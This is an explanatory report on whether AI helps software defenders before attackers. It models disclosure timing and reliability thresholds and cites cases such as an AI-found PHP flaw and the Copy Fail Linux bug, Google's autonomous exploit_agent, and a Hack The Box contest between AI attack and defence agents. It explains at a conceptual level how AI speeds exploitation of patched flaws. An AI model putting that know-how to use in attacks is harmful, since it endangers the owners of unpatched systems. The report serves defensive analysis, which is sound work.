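# Does AI Help Defenders Before It Helps Attackers? Timing in Software Security, Biosecurity and Public Reasoning

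## What it means for a defence to arrive in time

Many abilities of AI systems are dual-use, meaning that they can help both defenders and attackers. A model that reads source code well can help a software company repair a flaw or help a criminal exploit it. Knowledge of viruses is used to make vaccines and could be used to make weapons. A system that argues well can persuade a person to drop a false belief or to adopt one. Security researchers have long debated how particular technologies affect the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is relative to defending. Timing is a narrower question about which use becomes practical first, how long the gap lasts, and whether defenders can finish their work within it.

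In early August 2026 Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at the security company Wiz, had an AI agent check whether a known weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, also worked against Drupal, a similar program. It didn't, but after eight hours the agent reported a vulnerability (a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security) in PHP, the programming language both programs depend on. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays reporting by TIME, Tzadik at first thought the model had made a mistake. The flaw was real and more than a decade old. Researchers at another firm, Calif, who worked with OpenAI, separately used AI to find a related flaw. About 15 people from the two companies spent several weeks on a patch, the corrected code that users install.

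Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that users got 18 hours' notice of a patch, but details of the flaw leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Calif had accidentally published a video of its exploit, a working procedure for using a vulnerability, and outsiders used their own AI tools to work back from the video to the flaw. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and several European government websites went offline. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, recorded thousands of attempts to use the flaw before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Cloudflare's figures count attempts rather than successful break-ins, and TIME's report, Booth's *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (2026), presents the episode as a near miss.

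### Four dates and one condition

Talk of when AI "can do" something often runs four dates together:

- the date on which someone demonstrates the capability (for PHP, the day of Tzadik's eight-hour run);
- the date on which defenders can use it (when PHP's developers had the two firms' reports);
- the date on which attackers can use it (when the details leaked in October);
- the date on which protection is in place (when a given website runs the corrected PHP, which differs from site to site).

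Write D for the date on which defenders gain the capability and A for the date on which attackers gain a comparable one. The defenders' head start is h = A − D, which is negative if attackers come first. The attack delay, a, is the time attackers then need to cause harm, so harm begins at A + a. The protection delay, d, is the time defenders need to get protection working in the places that need it, so protection begins at D + d. A defence is in time if D + d falls no later than A + a. Subtracting D from both sides leaves

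d ≤ h + a

The date of the demonstration, which usually gets the headlines, does not affect the result. Nor does a positive h settle it, because defenders can start late and still win if attacking is slow, or start early and lose if protecting takes too long. In the PHP case, defenders had about eleven weeks between the discovery and the leak. Attackers then needed only hours, and ordinary websites had no patch to install when the attempts began. The flaw was therefore a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has published a fix, even though defenders had found it first.

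The "capability" in these definitions can be a general skill or a single finding. For a single flaw, h lasts as long as the flaw stays secret. For a general skill, such as finding flaws, h lasts until attackers can get a model that is about as good at it. That will often be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Once such a model is released, nobody can revoke access to it. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced systems and its wide availability. AI also affects a and d through uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what they could do with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift shortens a for attackers and d for defenders, but only in the steps that AI can speed up.

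### One Linux flaw, in time and too late

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from the spring of 2026, has clearer dates and shows both outcomes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* (2026) reported that Taeyang Lee, of the security firm Theori, found it with the company's AI tool for analysing source code. The flaw had been in the kernel, the core of the operating system, since 2017. Anyone with an account on an affected machine can use it to take complete control. Its entry in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities, is CVE-2026-31431. The dates up to 30 April below come from a UCLA security notice (2026), and the last two come from Borecraft (2026), a small technical site.

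| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Lee reports the flaw to the Linux security team | 0 |
| 1 April | Developers add the fix to the main Linux source code | 9 |
| 22 April | The flaw receives its CVE number | 30 |
| 29 April | Theori discloses the flaw to the public | 37 |
| 30 April | A working exploit is public and reports of attacks have appeared | 38 |
| 12 May | Microsoft's planned date for the fix in WSL2, its version of Linux inside Windows | 50 |
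| 15 May | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to patch | 53 |

If attackers gained the finding at disclosure, then h is 37 days, a is about one day, and protection had to be working by day 38. An administrator who built a new kernel from the main source code on 1 April had d = 9, with 29 days to spare. Someone who relied on Windows Update for WSL2 had d = 50 at best and was at least 12 days late. An agency that took all the time it was allowed was 15 days late. One day may be too short for a, since in early May Microsoft still described the attacker activity it saw as preliminary testing. But even if a were a week, the deadline would move only to day 44, and the WSL2 user and the agency would still miss it.

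Each machine has its own d, so the useful quantity is the share of machines with working protection by day h + a. For Copy Fail that share was probably low, since the UCLA notice described most Linux distributions released since 2017 as affected when the news came out. An unclear warning also delays protection, because administrators who cannot tell what to do take longer to act. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported complaints from researchers that Theori's AI-generated disclosure was unhelpful.

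The 37 days are also a generous reading of h. The fix was in public source code from 1 April, and anyone can compare a program before and after a patch to see which lines changed. Security researchers call a flaw of this kind an n-day: its maker has fixed it, but it stays open on every machine without the update. Suppose attackers learn of a flaw only from the patch, and split d into the time to write the fix, w, and the time to install it, i. The attackers' access then begins on the day the fix appears, so h = w, and the condition becomes

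w + i ≤ w + a, or simply i ≤ a

The weeks of private work cancel out. Finding the flaw early kept attackers from finding it first, which is very valuable, but it gives defenders no extra time to install the patch. Once the patch is released, the outcome depends on whether i or a is shorter, and AI is shortening a. In November 2026 Google described a system, which it calls exploit_agent, that compared old and new versions of popular website software around the clock, wrote attacks based on the differences and launched them against sites that had not updated, all without human approval. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, some of the language models behind it ran on the operator's own computers.

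Attackers may not even need the patch. Bruce Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relays a blogger's account of AI agents finding an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public fix. If that is common, h ends when rumours of the flaw spread, while defenders are still inside w. This happened with the PHP leak, which came about half a day before the planned patch. One blogger's experience is weak evidence of how often rumours are enough, but open-source developers usually discuss a flaw quietly among many people before fixing it, and that practice depends on rumours being useless to attackers.

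Defenders do not lose in every case, for two reasons. First, companies that run their software on their own servers control every copy, so i is close to zero. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which summarises research by Google, notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in live systems without requesting a CVE number. The condition then holds easily, but few people hear about it, which biases the public record towards failures. Second, most disclosed flaws are never attacked. Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, about one in 431. That average is less reassuring for the flaws AI finds. Half of those Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers think this is largely because people point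 these tools at sensitive software. When an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name differential technological development to an older and broader version of this idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). Nielsen (2024) traces the term to that paper but notes that the concept is older. Bostrom started from the premise that bans are unreliable. Somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and for a few technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal to everyone. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that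 reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, where he feared tiny self-replicating machines, he wanted defences deployed before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities.

In the notation above, Bostrom's rule for nanotechnology is d ≤ h. It is stricter than d ≤ h + a because it excludes the time attackers need. That seems the right standard for a weapon that could destroy the biosphere on first use, since nobody would want to rely on attackers being slow, but it would be needlessly strict for a website.

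In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into something closer to a policy tool. Their model is climate policy, in which governments sped up low-emission technologies instead of waiting for them. They propose looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to delay those that raise a risk and bring forward three kinds that lower it: defences, safety technologies and substitutes. This requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find both "sometimes viable", a modest claim that remained in the peer-reviewed version, published as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

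AI makes the second requirement hard to meet. It is possible to delay a weapon while speeding up a vaccine because they are different things, but a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as largely neutral between the two uses, and expect attackers to have the easier job because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Nobody can decide which use comes first by choosing which technology to invent. The remaining options are to choose who gets the model first and to make defenders faster once they have it.

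Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, emphasised the second of these in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls his approach d/acc, in which "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants more technology of the kinds that are better at protecting than destroying. He does not want protection to depend on trusting whoever is in charge, because a government or company that controls access to a dangerous tool can itself become a threat.

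A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin set out the criticism he had found most compelling, which was that if human-level AI is three years off and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences unless dangerous development is slowed as well. He largely accepted this. He suggested legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would push them to secure it in advance. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Accelerating defence only shortens d, which is not enough if h + a is shrinking faster. Cutting computing power would lengthen the time available, but it would also take AI away from defenders, so it would help mainly with work that does not depend on AI, such as installing updates or building vaccine plants.

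In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take the spread of AI as given. By their figures, the computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. A head start that depends on high costs therefore shrinks as costs fall. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

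Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend by training people to spot the emails and by giving very few of them access to sensitive files. It can prepare a remedy by planting false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he steals. Restrictions on who gets a model lengthen h, avoidance mostly lengthens a, and d measures the work of defence. Remedies are not part of the condition. They affect how much harm follows when a defence is late, so a society that is good at them can tolerate missing some deadlines.

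### Software, medicine and belief

The condition is the same in all three domains, but different steps make up d. In software, copying a patch takes almost no effort, so once a patch exists, the delay comes from installing it on machines that belong to millions of different owners. AI can make writing patches much faster without speeding up installation much.

Medicines can't be copied like software. Once one is designed, people still have to test it for safety and effect, manufacture it, ship it and give it to patients one at a time, so faster design shortens only the first step. An imagined 2042 outbreak in Buterin's 2025 essay shows the difference, perhaps by accident. Pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, because that takes only a software update. Instructions for a vaccine are still weeks away, and in the meantime masks and air filters hold the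 disease back. Attackers who want to use a pathogen also have physical work to do, so they are likely to need much longer than the hours or days in the software cases.

Corrections can be copied as freely as software patches, but nobody can make another person accept one. In Bernardi and colleagues' election example, the first harm is that voters hold false views they would not otherwise have held. The defences they list are public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-made content, and provenance, meaning verifiable information about where a picture or recording came from and who altered it. All of these work only on people who look and who trust what they find. Awareness campaigns can also backfire, because once the public believes that fakes are indistinguishable from the real thing, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Elections also have a deadline fixed in advance.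 A correction that persuades everyone the day after the vote has failed, whatever h was, and the remaining remedy is to hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have each done.

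## Why attack and defence need different degrees of reliability

The dates on which attackers and defenders gain a capability depend partly on how often a model has to succeed before either side would use it. That success rate is the reliability threshold. If attackers can work with a model that usually fails and defenders can't, then releasing the model to everyone on the same day gives attackers a usable tool first, and h is negative. The argument that this is what happens has five steps:

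1. AI systems succeed at hard security tasks only some of the time.
2. A failed attack costs the attacker little, so the attacker can try again.
3. A failed defence can cost a great deal, and defenders have to succeed on every system they look after.
4. Attackers will therefore use a model at a lower success rate than defenders will.
5. Success rates rise as models improve, so a model good enough for attackers arrives before one good enough for defenders.

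Few people dispute that models are unreliable or that they are improving. People disagree about how little attackers lose when a model fails, and whether defenders can limit their own losses from failure too.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a small economic model of the success rate an attacker needs. If an attack costs C, succeeds with probability p and yields V, the expected gain is pV − C, so the attack is worth making when p > C/V. If each try costs $2 and the prize is $10,000, any success rate above 0.02% is enough.

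How reliable a defender's AI system needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do compared with how much harm its successes prevent. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system install patches without review. A good patch prevents an amount of harm B, and a bad one, which takes a ward's computers offline, causes an amount L. If p is the probability that a patch is good, the policy does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(B + L). If a bad patch causes nine times as much harm as a good one prevents, the system has to be right more than 90% of the time.

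### Retries, coverage and false alarms

The argument rests mostly on three short calculations, the first of which is about retrying. If each try at an attack has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Fourteen tries are enough for better than even odds.

Defenders face the opposite problem, because each system they protect adds another chance of failure. A defender who protects each of 1,000 systems with 99% success has a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.004%, of protecting them all. On average, ten will fail. To have an even chance of protecting all 1,000, the defender would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each.

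Detection is harder still, because attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 100,000 on a company's network is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. In 100,000 events it raises about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1% of alarms are real. Catching every attack would barely change that figure. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one harmless event in 100,000, for half the alarms to be real. Potter and colleagues list high false-positive rates among the weaknesses of existing AI detectors.

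### Where the sums go wrong

Repeated tries against the same target are not independent. Suppose an exploit can work on only one target in ten, and on that one it works half the time. The average success rate is still 5%, but 100 tries against a single target now succeed only about 10% of the time, because the exploit never works on the other nine targets in ten. An attacker who will accept any victim can instead try 100 different targets once each and expect about five successes. Cloudflare's millions of recorded attempts on the PHP flaw look like this kind of attack. The retry argument is therefore strong for a criminal who will accept any victim, but much weaker for a spy who wants one ministry's files.

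Retrying is also risky for the attacker when the defender can see it. If each try succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker shut out with probability q (because someone notices and blocks the account or fixes the flaw), then even an attacker who never gives up succeeds with probability p/(p + q). At p = 5%, that is 50% if q = 5% and 20% if q = 20%. Potter and colleagues write that attackers can rerun failed attacks "with minimal consequences", which in effect assumes that q is near zero. That is reasonable when an attacker develops an exploit on a private copy of the software, but doubtful on a live network with competent monitoring.

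The coverage sum ignores the tendency of machines that run the same software to fail together. The chance of no failures is therefore higher than 0.004%, and a bad day brings more than ten. The sum also counts any breach as a total defeat, when breaking into one machine is usually only the first of several steps. If an intrusion takes five steps, each works half the time and any failure ends the attempt, about 3% of attempts succeed. The attacker, rather than the defender, then has to succeed every time. Security engineers therefore put several barriers between an outsider and anything valuable.

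Defenders can also retry, in private and before anyone attacks. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025), one of Potter's co-authors, cites a 67% success rate on security tasks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given more trials. That result isn't specific to attackers, so a software company can run the same searches on its own code and fix what it finds.

Whether that protects the company depends on how much the searches overlap. Potter and colleagues hypothesize that because AI output is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, leaving attackers with flaws that defenders haven't fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of other searches. If the defender searches once and fixes everything found, about 40 flaws remain, and an attacker's search finds about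 24 of them. If the defender searches five times, about one flaw remains. Randomness is therefore a problem for a defender who searches only once, but it lets a defender who keeps searching find flaws that earlier searches missed. The remaining danger then comes from flaws that the defender's tools systematically miss but the attacker's don't.

### The verification gap

Retrying is useful only to someone who can tell which try worked. Attackers can usually tell easily, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that this explains why AI's first successes in security were offensive. Developers train models on tasks where a program can score thousands of attempts without a person involved. Checking whether an exploit ran is such a task, but checking whether a network is safe is not, because the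 answer depends on every path an attacker might take. He adds that a failed exploit doesn't show that the target is secure. Montenegro is an analyst at Futurum, a firm that advises technology companies, and his article presents an argument rather than measurements, but the basic distinction holds up.

A patch must close the security hole without breaking anything else. Suppose an AI system writes a good patch one time in five, and the company's tests accept every good patch and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 tries, 20 good patches and 4 bad ones pass, so one accepted patch in six is bad. Running the system 1,000 times gives more accepted patches, but one in six will still be bad unless the company improves its tests.

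Potter and colleagues compare two benchmarks whose results suggest how much AI agents' patching scores depend on the test. Both check that a patched program still works. BountyBench also checks whether the patch stops an exploit that a person wrote, and the best agents scored above 90%. SecCodePLT checks security by fuzzing, or feeding the program large numbers of varied inputs, and the best agents scored below 30%. The benchmarks use different code, so the stricter test can't account for the whole difference. Still, a defender who had only BountyBench's kind of test would think patching was nearly solved.

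What a machine can confirm depends on how narrow the claim is:

| Claim | How a machine can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This input corrupts the program's memory | Run it and watch for a crash or a memory error | Whether an attacker can turn the error into control |
| This exploit lets an outsider run commands | Run it against a copy and see whether a harmless command executes | Whether the real target has the same set-up |
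| This patch stops this exploit | Run the exploit again | Variants of the exploit |
| This patch breaks nothing else | Run the program's existing tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| This user should not be able to see this record | Compare the access with a written rule, if there is one | Whether the rule is right |
| This system has no flaws left | No general test exists | Nearly everything |

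Memory errors and command injection, where an attacker smuggles an instruction into ordinary input, are easy to confirm because the evidence is a physical event in the machine. Flaws in a program's rules are hard to confirm. If a nurse can open the records of patients on another ward, that may be a serious leak or hospital policy, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which. Even ordinary code can be hard to judge without context. Potter and colleagues note that many collections of "vulnerable" code contain wrong labels because a function may be dangerous only when another function calls it in a particular way.

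Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, is the main exception to the rule that nobody can confirm safety. It can rule out a whole class of flaws, but it is slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took tens of person-years, and engineers have to redo parts of such proofs when the software changes. AI may reduce this work a good deal, since software can check a proof as reliably as an attacker can check an exploit, but someone still has to state the right property to prove.

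Montenegro thinks better models will widen the verification gap about as often as they narrow it, because the missing test is inherent to defence, not a result of immature technology. This seems too strong, since a company can test a patch by running the attacker's exploit before and after applying it. He himself recommends defences that people can check: patches that close a specific hole, barriers between parts of a network, and log-in methods that a fake website can't capture. A defender who relies on these has a much smaller verification gap than one who relies on spotting intruders.

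### From a reliability gap to months

If models improve at a known rate, a difference in reliability can be converted into a difference in time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

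Suppose attackers will accept 50% success and defenders need 80%. For a 16-hour task, attackers can already use this model, but defenders have to wait until the 80% horizon grows from 3.1 to 16 hours. That is a factor of about 5.2, or log₂ 5.2 ≈ 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the wait is 9 to 10 months.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months. If doubling took three months, the wait would be about 7 months, and if it took seven, about 17 months. It also assumes that METR's tasks, which are not mainly security tasks, can stand in for attack and defence. The 16 hours is a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure, so the gap is uncertain too. Nobody has shown that 50% and 80%, the thresholds METR reports, are the right ones to use.

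Other thresholds give very different answers. METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve, in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task doubles in length. Extending the curve to 99% puts that level 7.9 doublings after the 50% level, a lag of more than two and a half years. Extending it down to 5%, for an attacker who accepts that success rate, adds about 20 months to the lag. The curve is least trustworthy at these extremes, so the figures show only that the thresholds matter at least as much as the pace of progress.

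Even the modest version could cancel a head start. Montenegro cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart that leading open-weight models trail the best models on cyber tasks by about four to seven months. If defenders get the best model at once but need another 9 to 10 months before they can trust it, and attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, h is between minus 2 and minus 6 months.

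For work that a machine can check, though, most of this gap disappears. Three independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, and a defender with a good test can identify it the same day. The months-long gap remains for defensive work that nobody can check easily, such as deciding whether an alert is real or whether a change is safe to install on old equipment. Attackers also have some tasks they can't check, such as staying hidden, but they may not need AI to complete long tasks. Participants in a January 2026 expert discussion, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), thought that even short-lived autonomy might be enough to speed up cyber operations, although AI remained unreliable over longer tasks.

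### What experts expect

Potter and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term because of three asymmetries. First, failure has different consequences for each side, as in the premises above. Second, defenders must test a fix, resolve conflicts with other software and install it widely, while attackers can pick out the machines that still lack it. Third, AI is good at providing the scale that attackers want but not the reliability that defenders want.

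They also list security skills that serve both attack and defence, which they call equivalence classes. A tool that tests a company's network for weaknesses can also be used to plan an attack on it. Analysis that traces a crash to its cause also shows an attacker which flaw to exploit. Software that installs and configures patches automatically could install malware the same way.

A review of 183 papers and reports, which runs to August 2025, fits fairly well with the argument that AI helps more where failures do less harm. In the review, AI had its largest real-world effect in attacks on people, such as scam messages, where a failed attempt does the attacker almost no harm. It had no measurable effect on developing or installing fixes, where mistakes can do a lot of damage. The pattern is suggestive, but AI also had little effect on most individual steps of attacks on computer systems, and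 incident reports seldom describe how an attacker worked. The review also predates the software flaws that AI found in 2026.

The economic model leads to an attacker advantage because Potter and colleagues assume that, early on, an extra dollar spent on attack raises the chance of a successful attack by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it. They justify that assumption with the asymmetries, so the model adds no independent evidence for their argument. They expect the advantage to fade as defenders get early access to models, fix the flaws that are easiest to find and prove more of their software correct.

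The experts they surveyed expected the same. On average, respondents thought the balance would favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. The sample was small and not random. The researchers emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. Another expert survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, found a similar but less lopsided view, with 57% expecting AI to tilt the balance toward attackers. In the same survey, 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve. Both can be true, because defence can improve more slowly than attack.

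### A live contest between attacking and defending agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly with a hacking game on Hack The Box, a training platform. Two teams each received an identical, deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, then had 15 minutes to defend their own machine and attack the other team's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defence, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address. There were 23 matches, so 46 team runs.

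Defenders did better on the simplest measure. They patched at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 runs (54.3%), while attackers broke in in 13 (28.3%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019). The lead vanished under stricter definitions of success:

| Outcome | Runs out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
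| Defender patched and kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did all that and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The drop from 25 to 11 reflects the second requirement of a patch, that it keep the machine available. In 14 of the 25 runs with a patch, the machine lost points for availability. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including those for remote log-in. Testing the changes on a copy of the machine might have prevented some of this, but the agents had 15 minutes and were working on a live system.

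The patches may also have protected less than the headline figure suggests, since fixing one flaw clearly did not guarantee that attackers would be kept out. A tally of the published match results shows that attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had patched something and 5 of the 21 on which it hadn't. This doesn't mean that patching was useless, because some break-ins may have come before the patch, and a machine with obvious flaws is easier both to repair and to attack.

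Attackers had trouble completing several steps in a row, as expected when each added barrier lowers the chance of success. They gained access in 13 runs, captured the flag (a file that proves a break-in) from an ordinary user account in 6, and took full control in only one. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In most of the runs where no attacker got in, it is hard to know whether the defence worked or the attack was poor, as Balassone and colleagues acknowledge for some of them.

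The paper concludes that claims of an inherent attacker advantage lack empirical support, but its data justify only a weaker conclusion. The two stricter comparisons showed no significant difference, but 46 runs are too few to rule out a large one. For the strictest comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead authors' company, Alias Robotics, makes the agent software used in the matches, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models of 2026, and nobody can rerun the matches on the same platform because Hack The Box closed that game in June 2025.

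The contest's rules also removed much of what Potter and colleagues think hurts defenders. Each agent had one machine to protect, rather than thousands, and could install a patch as soon as it was written. Attackers had only one target and 15 minutes, which left them little room to retry and no chance to move on to an easier victim. So the contest is decent evidence that one AI agent attacking a machine has no large, automatic advantage over another defending it. But the case for an attacker advantage rests mainly on the number of machines and delays in repairing them, which the contest did not test.

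## Which side gains first as AI capability grows

The Hack The Box contest gave both sides the same model and held its ability fixed. Many people think that when both sides' tools improve together, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out an argument for this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, several years before language models could find serious flaws.

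Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with the example of a land invasion. A country with few soldiers and a long border has to leave gaps, and an invader can mass its forces at one of them. If both armies grow a little, the invader can push more troops through the gap. But the border has a fixed length, so if both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover all of it. The invasion then stalls, because holding a position is easier than taking it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early effect gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation.

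In software, the flaws play the part of points along the border. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find D and fix them all. If both sides find flaws at random, each flaw the attackers find has a D/N chance of being one that the defenders have fixed. Attackers are therefore left with A × (1 − D/N) zero-days on average. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

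| Flaws each side finds | Chance that defenders have fixed a given flaw | Zero-days left to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

A better tool has the same effect as more effort. An improvement that lets each side find five flaws instead of one helps attackers, while an improvement from five to ten helps defenders.

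Extra defensive effort lowers the peak but doesn't remove it. If defenders find two flaws for every one that attackers find, attackers hold at most 1.25 zero-days on average, half as many as before. The peak still comes when defenders have found half the flaws, as it does at any ratio where defenders find at least half as many flaws as attackers. A head start can lower the peak further. If defenders have fixed nine of the ten flaws before attackers get the tool, attackers can never hold more than one zero-day.

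### How often both sides find the same flaw

Nobody knows how many flaws (N) real software has, and the conclusion depends heavily on that number. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, the expected overlap is A × D/N. If each side finds ten flaws in a program that has 20, about five will be the same. If the program has 1,000, the expected overlap is 0.1, and defenders would have to fix 100 flaws to remove, on average, one of the attackers' ten.

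The order in which people find flaws matters too. If both sides find flaws in the same order and defenders have found at least as many as attackers, attackers have no flaws that defenders don't know about, however many remain undiscovered. Real software probably falls between this case and one where all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose a program has ten easy flaws, which each side has a 90% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones, which each side has about a 1% chance of finding. Each side finds about ten flaws, and about eight of them are the same. If all 100 flaws were equally hard to find and each side still found ten, only about one would be the same.

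Security researchers argued about this long before AI could find flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that the search did much good. Publishing a fix leads to attacks on machines without it, which cause some amount of harm, P. If the finder keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case secret attacks cause harm S before the public ones begin. If r is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw, reporting it reduces expected harm only when

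r × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, r, the chance that a flaw is rediscovered, has to be above 80%. Rescorla thought it was far lower. It can't exceed the share of a program's flaws that anybody ever finds, and his data were consistent with people finding flaws at a constant rate, as if the supply were endless. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, estimated that the supply in OpenBSD, an operating system, was running down. His later work, with more data, suggested a later and slower decline.

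Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, and he acknowledged that this assumption weakened the case for searching for them. When a critic on a mailing list replied that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) called the matter an open question.

Better evidence came in 2017 from RAND, an American research organisation, which studied zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. As CyberScoop reported, outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the 5.7% is an estimate of D/N for a year of public searching. That is far below half, so on those figures better tools for both sides would have helped attackers. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. *Zero Days,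 Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) adds that the study compared private data with public data, so it would have missed any flaw that a second secretive group had found.

AI may have made it more common for separate searches to find the same software flaw. The notes to *release 10.5* (2026) of OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote machines, report a number of cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found. The developers concluded that attackers can probably find these flaws too, and began releasing fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

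The developers gave no count, and the later finders may have used the same AI models. That wouldn't weaken the developers' conclusion, because attackers can use those models too. More overlap between what defenders and attackers find helps defenders who fix flaws promptly, since each fix is more likely to remove a flaw attackers would have found, but defenders who leave flaws unfixed have less time before attackers find them too.

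AI has also shown that software has more flaws than it seemed to. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. By November 2026, according to Hackaday (2026), it had fixed more than 5,100 that year, nearly 1,100 of them in November. If flaws were running out, the same effort would lead to fewer fixes each month. The count did fall in November, from more than 1,400 in October, but one month's fall is weak evidence that flaws are running out.

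The kind of progress AI makes therefore matters as well as the amount. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled discovery rates that start high and then decline. Tools that find the same flaws faster help defenders, who may be able to finish before the software is released. More creative tools, which keep finding flaws for longer, may do more harm than good. In effect, a more creative tool raises N, so defenders who thought they had fixed eight flaws out of ten may have fixed eight out of a hundred.

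### The balance at four levels of AI

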